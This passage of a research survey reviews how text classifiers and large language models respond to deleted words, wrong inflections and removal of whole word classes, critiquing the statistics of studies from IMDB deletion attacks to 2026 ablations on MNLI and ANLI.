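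The program works down the ranking until the label changes. If a word is an adverb with a high score, it deletes the word. Otherwise it inserts an adverb before an adjective or replaces the word with a synonym, a typing error that happens to be a real word (*god* for *good*), or a genre keyword. Genre keywords signal one verdict within a genre and the opposite verdict overall, as *hilarious* might in reviews of horror films. Samanta and Mehta delete adverbs because most, like *truly*, only add emphasis, and a sentence usually stays grammatical without them. But deleting an adverb such as *never* or *hardly* can reverse the sentence's meaning.

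Samanta and Mehta attacked a convolutional neural network (CNN), an older design that applies small filters to features of the text. On IMDB film reviews, the attack lowered the CNN's accuracy from 74.53% to 32.55%. Without genre keywords, accuracy fell only to 57.31%, so more than half of the drop depended on them. Samanta and Mehta report no separate figure for deletion. The attack changed the label of 91% of the reviews, but accuracy probably fell no further because the attack is also applied to reviews the CNN had mislabeled, which corrects some errors.

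In *Evaluating Text Classification Robustness to Part-of-Speech Adversarial Examples*, Samadi and Sullivan (2024) tested deletion separately from other edits. They made 100 copies of each of 990 IMDB reviews and deleted ten random words from each copy. This fooled their CNN in 12,873 of the 99,000 cases, or 13%. At least one deleted word was a noun in 81.7% of these successes, a verb in 77.5% and an adjective in 68.4%. They concluded that the classifier was especially vulnerable to losing these parts of speech, but they did not compare the successes with the failures. If nouns make up just 16% of a text, ten random words will include at least one noun about 82% of the time, even if nouns matter no more than other words.

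They then built a selector that learns which removals work:

1. Remove random nouns, verbs and adjectives from reviews and record which edited versions fool the classifier.
2. Train a second network to predict success from the original review and the edited version.
3. Take 100 other reviews, make 100 edited versions of each, and let the second network score all 10,000.
4. Test the classifier on the 100 versions with the highest scores.

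The table gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent when the program could remove words from all three classes.

| Removal rate | IMDB | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 91 | 92 |
| 1% | 54 | 85 | 81 |
| 5% | 73 | 70 | 55 |
| 10% | 62 | 58 | 18 |
| 15% | 61 | 43 | 15 |

Removing 1% of the words lowered accuracy on IMDB from 97% to 54%. In one review of a documentary about Goebbels, removing either a single adjective or a single verb was enough to mislead the classifier. However, the 54% was measured on 100 examples that the selector had picked out of 10,000 as the most likely to fool the classifier. Some may be versions of the same review, since the program ranked all the versions together. The figure therefore does not mean that removing 1% of the words would fool the classifier on nearly half of all reviews.

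The program replaced each removed word with a placeholder, which keeps the neighbouring words apart and adds a symbol to the text, so some of the errors may be reactions to the placeholder. The definition of the rate is also unclear, because Samadi and Sullivan describe it once as a share of all the words in the review and once as a share of its nouns, verbs and adjectives.

Accuracy fell steadily on Amazon and Yelp as more words were removed, but on IMDB, removing more words often did less damage. Samadi and Sullivan infer from the IMDB results that which words are missing matters more than how many. This is plausible, but the selector may also have worked better at some deletion rates than at others, and the sample is small, with 100 examples from perhaps only a few reviews.

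### Deletion and wrong verb endings in transformers

Results for CNNs do not carry over directly to transformers. In Samadi and Sullivan's CNN, each filter passes on only its strongest response anywhere in the review, so deleting the word that caused that response can matter a great deal. Garg and Ramakrishnan's *BAE* (2020), which tests substitution rather than deletion and uses BERT to suggest the replacement words, found BERT more robust than a CNN and an LSTM, another older type of network. When Morris and colleagues reran this attack on SST-2, it succeeded against 72.7% of an LSTM's correct answers and 66.6% of BERT's.

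Moradi and Samwald's *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* provides the most useful evidence on how deletion itself affects transformers. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet (another transformer) and the older ELMo on clean text for five tasks, then tested all four with the same edits. One edit deletes a random word. Another gives a verb the wrong number, as in "What do a barometer measure?", and a third switches verbs between present and past. The edits are made without searching for ones that cause errors, so the results describe average-case performance. The table shows scores with at most one edit per example, measured as accuracy for sentiment, correlation with human ratings for sentence similarity, and F1 for the other tasks.

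| Task | Model | Clean | Word deleted | Verb number | Verb tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question classification | BERT | 90.4 | 75.1 | 88.2 | 89.0 |
| | RoBERTa | 93.1 | 76.2 | 89.5 | 89.4 |
| Sentiment | BERT | 92.2 | 73.7 | 88.2 | 90.1 |
| | RoBERTa | 94.0 | 74.5 | 88.7 | 88.6 |
| Finding names | BERT | 92.6 | 81.4 | 88.2 | 89.1 |
| | RoBERTa | 93.3 | 82.3 | 88.6 | 89.4 |
| Sentence similarity | BERT | 82.5 | 72.6 | 75.2 | 75.6 |
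| | RoBERTa | 83.9 | 74.1 | 75.7 | 76.7 |
| Question answering | BERT | 91.6 | 78.4 | 88.0 | 90.3 |
| | RoBERTa | 94.9 | 79.9 | 89.7 | 91.2 |

Averaged over the five tasks, deleting one word lowered BERT's score by 13.6 points, using the wrong verb number lowered it by 4.3, and changing the tense lowered it by 3.0. RoBERTa lost slightly more (14.4, 5.4 and 4.8 points), although it had been more robust than BERT against the errors Yin and colleagues found by search. XLNet scored within a point of RoBERTa under all three edits. ELMo started from lower scores on unedited text and lost about 12 points to deletion.

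Moradi and Samwald also tested repeating a word, which makes a sentence ungrammatical but removes no information. Repetition lowered BERT's scores by 1 to 5 points on question classification, sentiment analysis and question answering, while deletion lowered them by 13 to 19. On these tasks, the missing content seems to matter more than the broken grammar. On the other two tasks, repetition lowered scores nearly as much as deletion.

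Some other edits did more harm than deletion. On sentiment, BERT scored 73.7 after a deletion, 67.5 after synonym replacement and 62.0 after common misspellings. Averaged over all seven word-level edits, BERT's sentiment score fell by 11.0 points with one edit per example and by 16.7 with up to four.

The scores for deletion and for verb endings come from different samples. For deletion, negation and synonym replacement, three annotators selected 200 usable sentences per dataset. The verb edits were not checked, on the assumption that they rarely affect meaning in these tasks. This assumption is doubtful for sentence similarity, because changing the tense of one sentence can make the pair less similar. Some of the 7-point loss on that task may therefore come from correctly rating such pairs as less similar.

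A score on 200 examples has a margin of error of about plus or minus 6 points. Most of the losses from deletion are much larger than that, but the differences between the transformers are not. Moradi and Samwald also compare the scores on these examples with the clean score for the whole test set, not with the score for the same sentences before the deletion.

It is also unclear how many labels the sentiment scores are based on. Moradi and Samwald describe the dataset as having five, from very negative to very positive, but accuracies of 92 to 94% on unaltered text are typical of the two-label version. In 2016, Li and colleagues reported 52.6% as a leading result for five labels. Without knowing the number of labels, one cannot say how much of the above-chance accuracy survived.

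### When the changed answer is right

If the deleted word carried the sentiment or the negation, a model that changes its answer may be correct. An attack that ranks words by importance is more likely to delete such a word, because a good classifier's label depends most on the words that justify it. Li and colleagues found that, of three older networks, the most accurate reacted most strongly to the loss of words such as *greatest* and *worst*, and the least accurate reacted least. *Masterpiece*, *dreadful* and *pathetic* were among the words with the highest importance scores. A classifier that kept its answer after losing the only sentiment word in a sentence would be undersensitive.

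Looking for words with negative importance avoids this problem. A word has negative importance when the model does better without it, so the original sentence, whose label is known, already shows the weakness. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, deleting *skip* from the positive review "skip work to see it at the first opportunity" made the correct label more probable. Their network had evidently treated the word as a sign of a negative review wherever it occurred.

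Attacks need some other check that the original label is still correct for the edited text, and Samadi and Sullivan report none. They report only how often the classifier gave a different label, so readers cannot tell how many of those answers were wrong.

Samanta and Mehta relied on an automatic measure of similarity, which gave the original and edited IMDB reviews an average similarity of 0.92 with genre keywords and 0.97 without. Yet one of their published examples turns "a real winner" into "a real whiner" and "an interesting 2 hours" into "an 2 hours". The second edit removes *interesting*, which is praise and not an adverb. Such measures often compare averages over all the words of a text, and losing one decisive word from a long review hardly changes the average.

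A stricter approach protects certain words and then asks people to label the results. In *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020) built an attack that replaces, inserts and deletes words, favouring edits that keep the text fluent and make a wrong label more probable. For IMDB reviews, they did not let it edit sentiment words or negation. It still turned 98.7% of an LSTM's correct answers into wrong ones. Three volunteers then labelled 40 of the edited reviews, and in 99.2% of their judgements the classifier's new label was wrong. If the sample is representative, almost all of the attack's counted successes were real classifier errors.

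This shows that an attack can fool a classifier without removing the obvious evidence for its answer. It doesn't show that deletion alone would be enough, because Zhang and colleagues don't report results for each type of edit. The LSTM was also a weak target, with 83.1% accuracy on unaltered text. On natural language inference, where they did not restrict replacements by meaning, the same attack changed "a male has a device near his mouth" to "a man has a device near his car". The premise mentions a microphone in front of the man's mouth but no car, so the model's new answer, "neutral", was right.

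Moradi and Samwald checked deletion separately. The fall in usable sentences described earlier for sentiment recurred in the other four tasks:

| Dataset | Usable after one deletion | Usable after four deletions |
|---|---|---|
| TREC (question classification) | 90% | 46% |
| SST (sentiment) | 84% | 44% |
| CoNLL (finding names) | 77% | 43% |
| STS (sentence similarity) | 83% | 49% |
| WikiQA (question answering) | 91% | 57% |

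If a deletion changed the correct label, the annotators assigned the new label where they could and kept the sentence. The deletion scores therefore mix oversensitivity with undersensitivity, and Moradi and Samwald do not separate the two.

Ordinary readers may be less lenient than the annotators. In a separate study, 20 participants compared original texts with versions altered by deletion, synonym replacement, negation or a change of word order. They judged 39% of the altered texts meaningful and consistent with the label, 12% meaningful but in need of a new label, and 49% no longer meaningful. These figures pool all four kinds of edit, so the share for deletion alone is unknown. For milder edits, including the two verb changes, participants found 94% of the texts understandable with the meaning intact. If readers would also reject many of the 200 sentences that the annotators kept, the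 drop of 10 to 20 points for BERT and RoBERTa overstates their errors.

Jin and colleagues claimed that their substitution attack, TextFooler, preserves meaning and grammar. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) combined human ratings of individual replacements with a probability calculation and estimated that 96 to 99% of the attacks they analysed did not preserve meaning. Training BERT on similar edits and adding a processing step afterwards reduced the success rates of leading attacks to below 5%. None of these studies includes a comparable audit of deletion attacks on transformers, and only a certificate could rule out harmful deletions that a search missed.

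There is even less evidence on deleting a few words for large language models. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that typing errors and spacing changes lowered accuracy by several points even in the largest models tested, and that Claude Opus 4.5 was about as sensitive to them as open-weight models. These edits don't delete words. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) deleted more and more of a prompt to test whether models adapt when the task changes. Models were more likely to adapt when more content words were missing, but the effect was modest, about 0.3 standard deviations. They had more trouble with small changes to a pivotal word, which suggests that undersensitivity is at least as much of a concern in these models as oversensitivity. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested large language models with a much heavier edit, removing every word of one class.

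## Removing whole classes of words and seeing what survives

Deletion attacks search for a word whose removal changes a model's answer. Other studies delete far more words, often until no reader could tell what the text was about, and find that the model frequently still gives the same correct answer.

### Input reduction

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, reversed the usual attack. Their procedure, input reduction, also ranks words by leave-one-out importance, but it repeatedly deletes the lowest-scoring word and ranks the rest again for as long as the model's answer stays the same. They estimated importance from gradients to make fewer queries, and used beam search to find shorter inputs that kept the same answer. They shortened only the question or the hypothesis and left the accompanying passage, premise or image unchanged.

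According to one passage, the Panthers practised at San Jose State before the Super Bowl and the Broncos at Stanford. The question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The procedure deleted *Broncos* first, and without that word nobody can tell which team the question is about. The model still answered "Stanford University", and its confidence stayed at about 90% as further deletions shortened the question to "Where did practice Super?" It gave the same answer to "did practice Super?", but with only 40 to 50% confidence.

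Feng and colleagues ran the procedure on SQuAD, on SNLI (the forerunner of MNLI) and on VQA, a set of questions about images. Then, for each task, they gave people 200 examples that the model had answered correctly. The table shows human accuracy in per cent, or F1 for SQuAD.

| Task | Average words left | People, full text | People, remnant |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.3 | 81 | 32 |
| SNLI, entailment | 1.5 (all labels) | 76 | 28 |
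| SNLI, neutral | | 55 | 53 |
| SNLI, contradiction | | 76 | 61 |
| VQA | 2.3 | 76 | 41 |

The models answered all of these remnants correctly, because the procedure stops deleting words before the answer changes. People did about as well on remnants of neutral examples as on the full hypotheses, probably because "neutral" is a sensible label for a hypothesis of one or two words. The models' confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA.

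These were pre-transformer networks, and Feng and colleagues blamed the result mainly on overconfidence, because nothing in training teaches a network to lower its confidence on nonsense. *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering* (Longpre, Lu and DuBois, 2020) found that pre-trained transformers didn't need longer remnants, even though their confidence is usually better calibrated. SQuAD questions shrank from an average of 11.5 tokens to 2.3 for BERT and 2.7 for XLNet, and BERT was more confident about the remnant than about the full question in 85% of cases. People gave exactly the right answer to 82% of the full questions, 32% of BERT's remnants and 17% of questions shortened at random.

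Longpre and colleagues also doubt that quirks of one dataset explain the result. They tested models on remnants produced by a model trained on a different dataset. On average, these remnants closed 47% of the performance gap between randomly shortened questions and full ones. The researchers concluded that the remnants may carry useful signals that people cannot interpret.

That argument rules out shortcuts specific to one dataset, but not shortcuts that work on all of them. The answers in every dataset are spans of the passage, so a shortcut such as choosing the most prominent name or date would transfer between them. On SQuAD, the most common remnant was an empty question (40%), which suggests that the passage alone often determines the model's choice.

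Input reduction is also a search for a shortened input on which a model keeps its answer. Deleting the least important word at each step favours inputs on which the model has high confidence, so the method measures the worst case of undersensitivity. It cannot show how often the model would keep its answer if someone chose the deletions independently of the model.

### Removing a word class from MNLI and ANLI

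Word-class ablation sets in advance which words to delete, according to their class. In 2021, Talman and colleagues tagged every word in MNLI's development set with its class, then made copies that either lacked one class, such as nouns, or kept only two to four classes. They fine-tuned BERT on intact MNLI pairs and tested it on each copy. They did the same with ANLI and RoBERTa-large. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with retention (R) calculated from it.

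| Words removed | BERT, MNLI | R | RoBERTa, ANLI round 1 | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7 | 100 | 73.8 | 100 |
| Conjunctions | 82.8 | 98 | 70.2 | 91 |
| Pronouns | 82.0 | 97 | 69.6 | 90 |
| Numbers | 81.7 | 96 | 58.7 | 63 |
| Determiners | 79.3 | 91 | 69.5 | 89 |
| Adjectives | 74.6 | 82 | 60.2 | 66 |
| Verbs | 74.0 | 81 | 54.6 | 53 |
| Adverbs | 72.4 | 78 | 67.1 | 83 |
| Nouns | 69.8 | 72 | 43.7 | 26 |
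| All but nouns and verbs | 52.9 | 39 | – | – |

BERT kept almost three quarters of its above-chance accuracy on MNLI when all nouns were removed from both sentences in each pair. Keeping only the nouns and verbs lowered accuracy much more, though one might expect those words to carry most of the meaning.

Among the noun-free pairs that BERT labelled correctly were these two:

| Premise without nouns | Hypothesis without nouns | Correct label |
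|---|---|---|
| To be sure, not all are. | Every single is a. | Contradiction |
| The, or Where the? | The of saving. | Entailment |

In the first pair, *not all* still conflicts with *every single*, so a careful reader might also guess "contradiction". The second pair gives a reader no basis for choosing a label. A random guess is right a third of the time, so one correct label proves little, but 69.8% accuracy over the whole set is far above chance. Unlike Feng and colleagues, the 2021 study doesn't report human accuracy on its damaged pairs, so its claim that they are unintelligible is supported only by examples.

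Talman and colleagues took the contrast between MNLI and ANLI as a measure of the datasets' quality. ANLI's adversarial design should have removed many of the cues that remain in MNLI. In ANLI's rounds 2 and 3, removing nouns lowered accuracy to 36.0% and 32.4%, around chance, but accuracy on intact text was only 48.9% and 44.4%.

The datasets differ in other ways too. Removing numbers lowered RoBERTa's score on ANLI round 1 by 15 points and BERT's score on MNLI by 2, probably because ANLI's early rounds consist of Wikipedia passages full of names and dates. ANLI's premises are also much longer, and the models were different. Removing nouns could lower scores more on one dataset because more of its questions are about named things.

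### Differences between tasks

In *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2022) extended the test to eight GLUE tasks, using the smaller version of RoBERTa. For the R values below, chance is 33% for MNLI, 50% for the two-label tasks, and zero for CoLA and STS-B, whose scores are correlations.

| Task | Question | Intact | No nouns | R | No verbs | R |
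|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Is the review positive? | 94.6 | 87.3 | 84 | 89.3 | 88 |
| MRPC | Are the sentences paraphrases? | 88.7 | 82.4 | 84 | 85.5 | 92 |
| MNLI | Does the hypothesis follow? | 87.9 | 72.9 | 72 | 77.6 | 81 |
| STS-B | How similar are the sentences? | 90.1 | 56.1 | 62 | 85.5 | 95 |
| QQP | Do two questions ask the same thing? | 91.3 | 72.6 | 55 | 86.0 | 87 |
| QNLI | Does the text answer the question? | 92.6 | 71.0 | 49 | 87.4 | 88 |
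| CoLA | Is the sentence grammatical? | 64.1 | 17.8 | 28 | 4.3 | 7 |
| RTE | Does the hypothesis follow? | 70.0 | 53.8 | 19 | 65.7 | 78 |

A review's sentiment can survive the removal of its nouns because adjectives and adverbs carry much of it. An automatic emotion lexicon gave the correct sentiment for 383 of the 761 noun-free reviews that RoBERTa labelled correctly. About two thirds of MRPC's pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always answered "paraphrase" would score 68%, which makes the high score on MRPC less impressive. Of the noun-free MRPC pairs that RoBERTa got right, 76% still contained two words that a paraphrase dictionary lists as equivalent.

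A grammatical sentence usually becomes ungrammatical without its verbs, so a model that changes its answer on CoLA is right, although the change is scored as an error against the original label. RoBERTa's collapse on CoLA therefore shows that its output does respond to missing words when the task is about grammar. The same deletions matter less on MNLI because other features of the text are enough to predict the label.

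The model might also reconstruct the missing words, since it was pre-trained to fill gaps. Talman and colleagues tested this on MRPC by hiding the first noun of a sentence and asking RoBERTa to predict it. It succeeded in 34% of intact sentences and in 15% of those without their other nouns. For verbs, the figures were 66% and 31%. Reconstruction could explain some of the surviving accuracy, but the gap was marked in this test, while nothing marks where words are missing in the ablated texts.

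### The 2026 replication

For large language models, another possible explanation is memorisation. They were trained on much of the web, which may include the test items and their answers, so a model might recognise a damaged item. In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis repeated the experiments with eight such models. They first reproduced the older MNLI results to within 0.6 points.

The researchers asked each model for a one-word answer without training it on the task. Where they had access to the model's scores for the possible answers, they calculated R from centred accuracy, which corrects for a constant preference for one label. The table compares the models with fine-tuned RoBERTa. The ANLI figures are averages over the three rounds.

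| System | MNLI, intact | R without nouns | ANLI, intact | R without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 87.8 | 72 | 56.1 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70 | 61.6 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 68 | 51.4 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 63 | 75.2 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 71.4 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49 | 57.7 | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 47 | 55.6 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 36 | 63.6 | 23 |
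| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 71.8 | 43 | 77.9 | 38 |

With whole classes of words removed, every system that answers directly kept 36 to 72% of its above-chance performance on MNLI but only 14 to 29% on ANLI. Model size made little difference to retention. The two OLMo models, which were trained on the same data, had almost identical retention on MNLI, although the larger one scored 10 points higher on intact ANLI.

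The answer bias affects the exact values. Removing nouns raised the share of MNLI items to which GPT-4o gave the label it was biased towards from 38% to 65%, and correcting for this by centring reduced its loss of accuracy from 28 to 21 points. Mistral Large 3 returned no label scores, so its R of 36 is uncorrected and may be too low. The contrast between the datasets does not depend on the correction, since it also appears in a measure that is unaffected by a model's threshold between labels.

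Grok 4.7, the only model tested that reasons before answering, kept nearly as much of its performance on ANLI as on MNLI. It was also the only system to do better on intact ANLI than on intact MNLI. Reasoning may reduce a model's reliance on surface cues, but the evidence comes from one model, scored on raw answers to 400 items per task.

### Memorised answers or shortcuts

If memory kept the answers stable, models should do best on the benchmark that overlaps most with their training data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis checked this in three ways:

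- They hid a word in each item and asked Qwen3.8-27B to supply it. After they excluded words that the model could copy from elsewhere in the item, it recovered 29% on MNLI and 27 to 34% on the ANLI rounds.
- They measured how probable each item's least likely tokens were to a model, since text seen in training tends to contain fewer surprises. For OLMo 3 32B, the first two ANLI rounds looked the most familiar. Qwen showed no such pattern.
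- They searched OLMo's public pre-training data for 13-word sequences from the items. They found premises from 72% of ANLI round 1 and 71% of round 2, but from only 21% of MNLI. Long hypotheses from either dataset were rare, at 1 to 4%.

The overlap is therefore larger for the dataset on which the models are less robust. Within each dataset, the models were no more robust on items whose premises appeared in the training data than on the rest. Only 7 of 80 comparisons showed a reliable difference, some in each direction, and chance alone would produce about four.

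The shortcut explanation leads to a different prediction. If cues in the hypothesis preserve the answer, items that can be answered from the hypothesis alone should survive damage best, provided the damage spares the cues. To find these items, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs of the hypotheses, without the premises. It labelled 54% of MNLI and 42 to 43% of ANLI correctly, compared with 33% by chance. They called the items it got right "easy" and the others "hard".

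On MNLI, this prediction held for the two OLMo models and Qwen. When the whole premise was missing, easy items lost 17 to 18 points less than hard ones in the OLMo models. Without nouns, easy items lost 7.5 points less in OLMo 3 32B, 4.0 less in OLMo 3 7B and 2.0 less in Qwen. When only nouns and verbs remained, easy items instead lost 2 to 4 points more than hard ones. That edit removes *not*, *no* and *never*, the strongest cues in MNLI's hypotheses.

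Adverbs, which include *not* and *never* in the study's tagging scheme, provide further evidence. They are the only class whose removal clearly hurt the four open-weight models more on MNLI (R of 73 to 77) than on ANLI (82 to 84). Adding adverbs to texts reduced to nouns and verbs raised R by about 20 points on MNLI and by 5 or less on ANLI.

The other five models did not show this pattern consistently on MNLI. GPT-4o even lost 9 points more on easy items than on hard ones when nouns were removed. These five models' training data are not public, so they could have memorised MNLI.

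### Items that no model could have seen

To rule out memorization, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new items. Most of the premises came from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, wrote hypotheses for them in two styles, one following the instructions given to MNLI's annotators and the other avoiding known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Fourteen volunteers labelled the items without seeing the intended answer. After the researchers discarded disputed and flagged items, 168 in MNLI's style and 148 without known cues remained, along with 52 pairs taken from revisions of Wikipedia articles.

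Negation appeared in 39% of the MNLI-style contradictions and in none of the cue-free ones. The hypothesis-only classifier, still trained on MNLI, was right on 66% of the MNLI-style set and 42% of the cue-free set. The table gives R.

| Model | No nouns: MNLI style | No nouns: cue-free | Only nouns and verbs: MNLI style | Only nouns and verbs: cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
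| OLMo 3 7B | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50 | 42 | – | – |

With nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style items than on the other items. The reverse was true for the seven models tested with only nouns and verbs left in. When nouns were removed from the MNLI-style items, accuracy fell 11 to 28 points less on easy items than on hard ones, and this difference was statistically reliable in seven of the eight models. Memorization cannot explain any of these results.

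Part of the reversal can be explained without shortcuts. Deleting *not* from a contradiction often changes the correct label, so some of the changed answers may not be errors. The cue-free hypotheses are also longer, so more text remains after the deletion. The results from deleting nouns are better evidence for shortcuts because that edit leaves the negation in place.

Hypothesis cues seem to explain only part of the gap between MNLI and ANLI. The average difference in R is 13 points between the two styles, but 29 between MNLI and ANLI. Even on cue-free items, the models kept 37 to 57% without nouns, well above their results on ANLI. ANLI's long passages and many names and numbers may explain some of the rest, and so may cues that the classifier missed, such as words shared by premise and hypothesis.

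Another complication is that language models wrote the hypotheses. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) reports that a BERT model trained only on SNLI's hypotheses correctly labelled 72% of SNLI's test items, but 88% of a set that GPT-4 wrote. Language models apparently exaggerate the annotators' habits, so the new MNLI-style items may contain stronger cues than MNLI does. This fits the classifier's higher score on them, 66% against 54%.

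Talman and Chatzikyriakidis list several limits of their study. Most new items have a label from only one volunteer, and none of the volunteers was a native English speaker. The search of the training data covered an earlier version of OLMo's corpus and could find only verbatim copies. They used a single prompt for each task, and all the texts are in English. They conclude that shortcuts explain the surviving accuracy better than memorisation does. They do not conclude that the models cannot draw inferences, and every model scored between 93 and 98% on intact cue-free items.

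### Answers from background knowledge

A model can also keep its answer because it has already learned the facts. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used 1,519 yes/no questions from BioASQ, a collection of biomedical questions with evidence passages. They damaged the passages and left the questions intact. A classifier that saw only the questions did no better than always giving the more common answer, so the wording of the questions contained no obvious cue to the correct answer.

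Because the models tended to answer "yes" when the evidence was poor, the researchers measured AUC, the probability that a random item whose correct answer is "yes" gets a higher "yes" score than a random item whose correct answer is "no". With all the evidence removed, five models kept 64 to 89% of their above-chance AUC, compared with 26 to 51% on MNLI without premises. With only nouns and verbs left in the evidence, they kept 83 to 96%, compared with 38 to 47% on MNLI.

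The same stability thus has different causes in the two datasets. The researchers found no sign that the models had memorised the BioASQ questions, and attribute the result to general biomedical knowledge. Removing function words had little effect here, which supports the view that the large drops in performance on MNLI come from cues in those words.

### Programming problems with missing text

Memory of particular problems is a more plausible explanation in programming tests. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* used 50 problems from LeetCode, a practice site whose tasks and solutions are widely available online. The deletion test removed a tenth of the remaining tokens from each problem description at each of ten steps. Programs that GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote from the shortened descriptions still passed the original problem's tests about 85% of the time, roughly the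 same rate as with intact descriptions.

The stated procedure removes a tenth of the remaining text, ten times over. That leaves 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so the final prompts would have lost about 65% of their text, rather than the 90% the paper reports. The procedure also left code and punctuation in place, including the name of the function to be written, which often describes the task. When the researchers replaced that name with the neutral word *solved*, the median pass rate fell to 65%.

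The function name was evidently an important cue, but the experiment does not separate recognising a famous problem from inferring a plausible task, either of which a skilled programmer could do. New problems with equally descriptive function names would help to distinguish the two, as the new inference items did for MNLI.

### Prompts without function words

People now remove function words from prompts because many providers charge by the token. This has led to several tests on current models, and the results depend heavily on which words are removed.

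*LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk et al., 2025) removed words from MMLU questions, which have four answer options, so chance accuracy is 25%. Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 43.0% to 41.5% without articles (R = 92) and to 36.5% without any stopwords (R = 64). When GPT-4o removed only the stopwords and punctuation it classed as unnecessary, accuracy was 40.3% (R = 85). Standard stopword lists include *not*, so removing every stopword may have lowered accuracy partly by changing what some questions meant.

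Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, found that dropping function words had almost no effect on five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Average accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +0.3 points on six benchmarks of arithmetic, programming and multiple-choice questions. Accuracy fell far more when another language model compressed the question, dropping by 26 points on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Hu and colleagues attribute most of the damage in their tests to the loss of the question's original tokens, although compression also sometimes changed the question's meaning.

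The two studies agree that articles matter little. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also found this, as their models kept 91 to 95% of their performance on both MNLI and ANLI without determiners. Prepositions and conjunctions often express relations that a reader cannot recover from the other words, so removing them along with everything else on a stopword list is a much harsher edit than removing articles.

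*CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on five benchmarks. The mildest edit removes determiners, prepositions, conjunctions, particles, modal verbs and the *to* of infinitives from the prompt. The next keeps only nouns, verbs and numbers, and the third keeps only nouns and numbers. Accuracy fell with each step, and replies often grew longer. The mildest edit shortened GPT-5.4's prompts by 15 tokens on average but lengthened its replies by 18, which raised the cost by 15%.

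Tighter limits on reply length may also have contributed to the fall in accuracy, so the deeper levels do not isolate the effect of the missing words. Adeyemi and colleagues lowered the maximum reply at each level, from 400 tokens for intact prompts to 300, 200, 150 and finally 20 for prompts cut to 15 words. A model that needs several steps to solve an arithmetic problem could fail with a 20-token limit even if it had the full question.

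Chokshi (2026), in *Lexical Prompt Compression for Large Language Models*, removed stopwords other than negations and question words from 1,242 prompts to GPT-4o-mini, shortening the prompts by 30%. On a scale where 1 means identical meaning, the new replies averaged 0.86 similarity to the originals, compared with 0.97 when the prompt was unchanged. With a nearly identical set of edits, similarity was lowest, at 0.67, on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a short scene. Chokshi suggests that small words establish the exact situation in these items. The study did not score whether replies were correct, so the results don't show how removing the words affected accuracy.

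## Training on perturbed text

An obvious remedy for a model that fails on wrong inflections or missing words is to train it on such text, but each edited example needs a label. A wrong inflection rarely changes the correct answer, so the example can usually keep its original label. A deletion may remove the evidence for that label, and a model that learns to give the old answer anyway becomes more undersensitive. Most researchers have kept the original label for both kinds of edit, but Feng and colleagues trained their models to be less confident when too little text was left.

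### Fine-tuning on sampled inflections

The most direct approach would run MORPHEUS on every training example. SQuAD 2.0 has about 130,000 of them, each of which could take dozens of queries, and Tan and colleagues judged this far too slow. They used the attack only to find out which endings do harm, and produced the training data by random sampling:

1. Take the evaluation examples on which MORPHEUS lowered the model's score by any amount.
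2. Count how often each inflection occurs in them, such as the plural, the past tense or the *-ing* form.
3. In every training example, replace each noun, verb and adjective with a random form of the same word and class, with probabilities proportional to the counts.
4. Do this four times per example and add the four copies to the original.
5. Train the already fine-tuned model on the combined data for one more epoch, meaning one pass through all of it.

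Suppose the verb counts were 400 base forms, 300 *-ing* forms, 200 *-s* forms and 100 past forms. Step 3 would turn *returned* into *return* 40% of the time, into *returning* 30% and into *returns* 20%, and leave it unchanged 10% of the time. Sampling doesn't query the model, so it is fast even for large datasets.

The table gives F1 for SpanBERT on SQuAD 2.0 and BLEU for the English-to-French model Transformer-big. "Old attack" means the sentences MORPHEUS found for the original model, and "new attack" means a new search against the retrained model.

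| Model and test set | Extra epochs | Clean | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpanBERT, answerable questions | 0 | 88.52 | 69.47 | – |
| | 1 | 86.80 | 85.17 | 82.76 |
| | 4 | 86.15 | 84.93 | 82.92 |
| SpanBERT, all questions | 0 | 87.71 | 73.26 | – |
| | 1 | 86.00 | 84.72 | 82.41 |
| | 4 | 87.08 | 85.93 | 84.71 |
| Transformer-big | 0 | 43.16 | 20.57 | – |
| | 1 | 39.84 | 31.79 | 31.43 |
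| | 4 | 40.60 | 31.99 | 30.82 |

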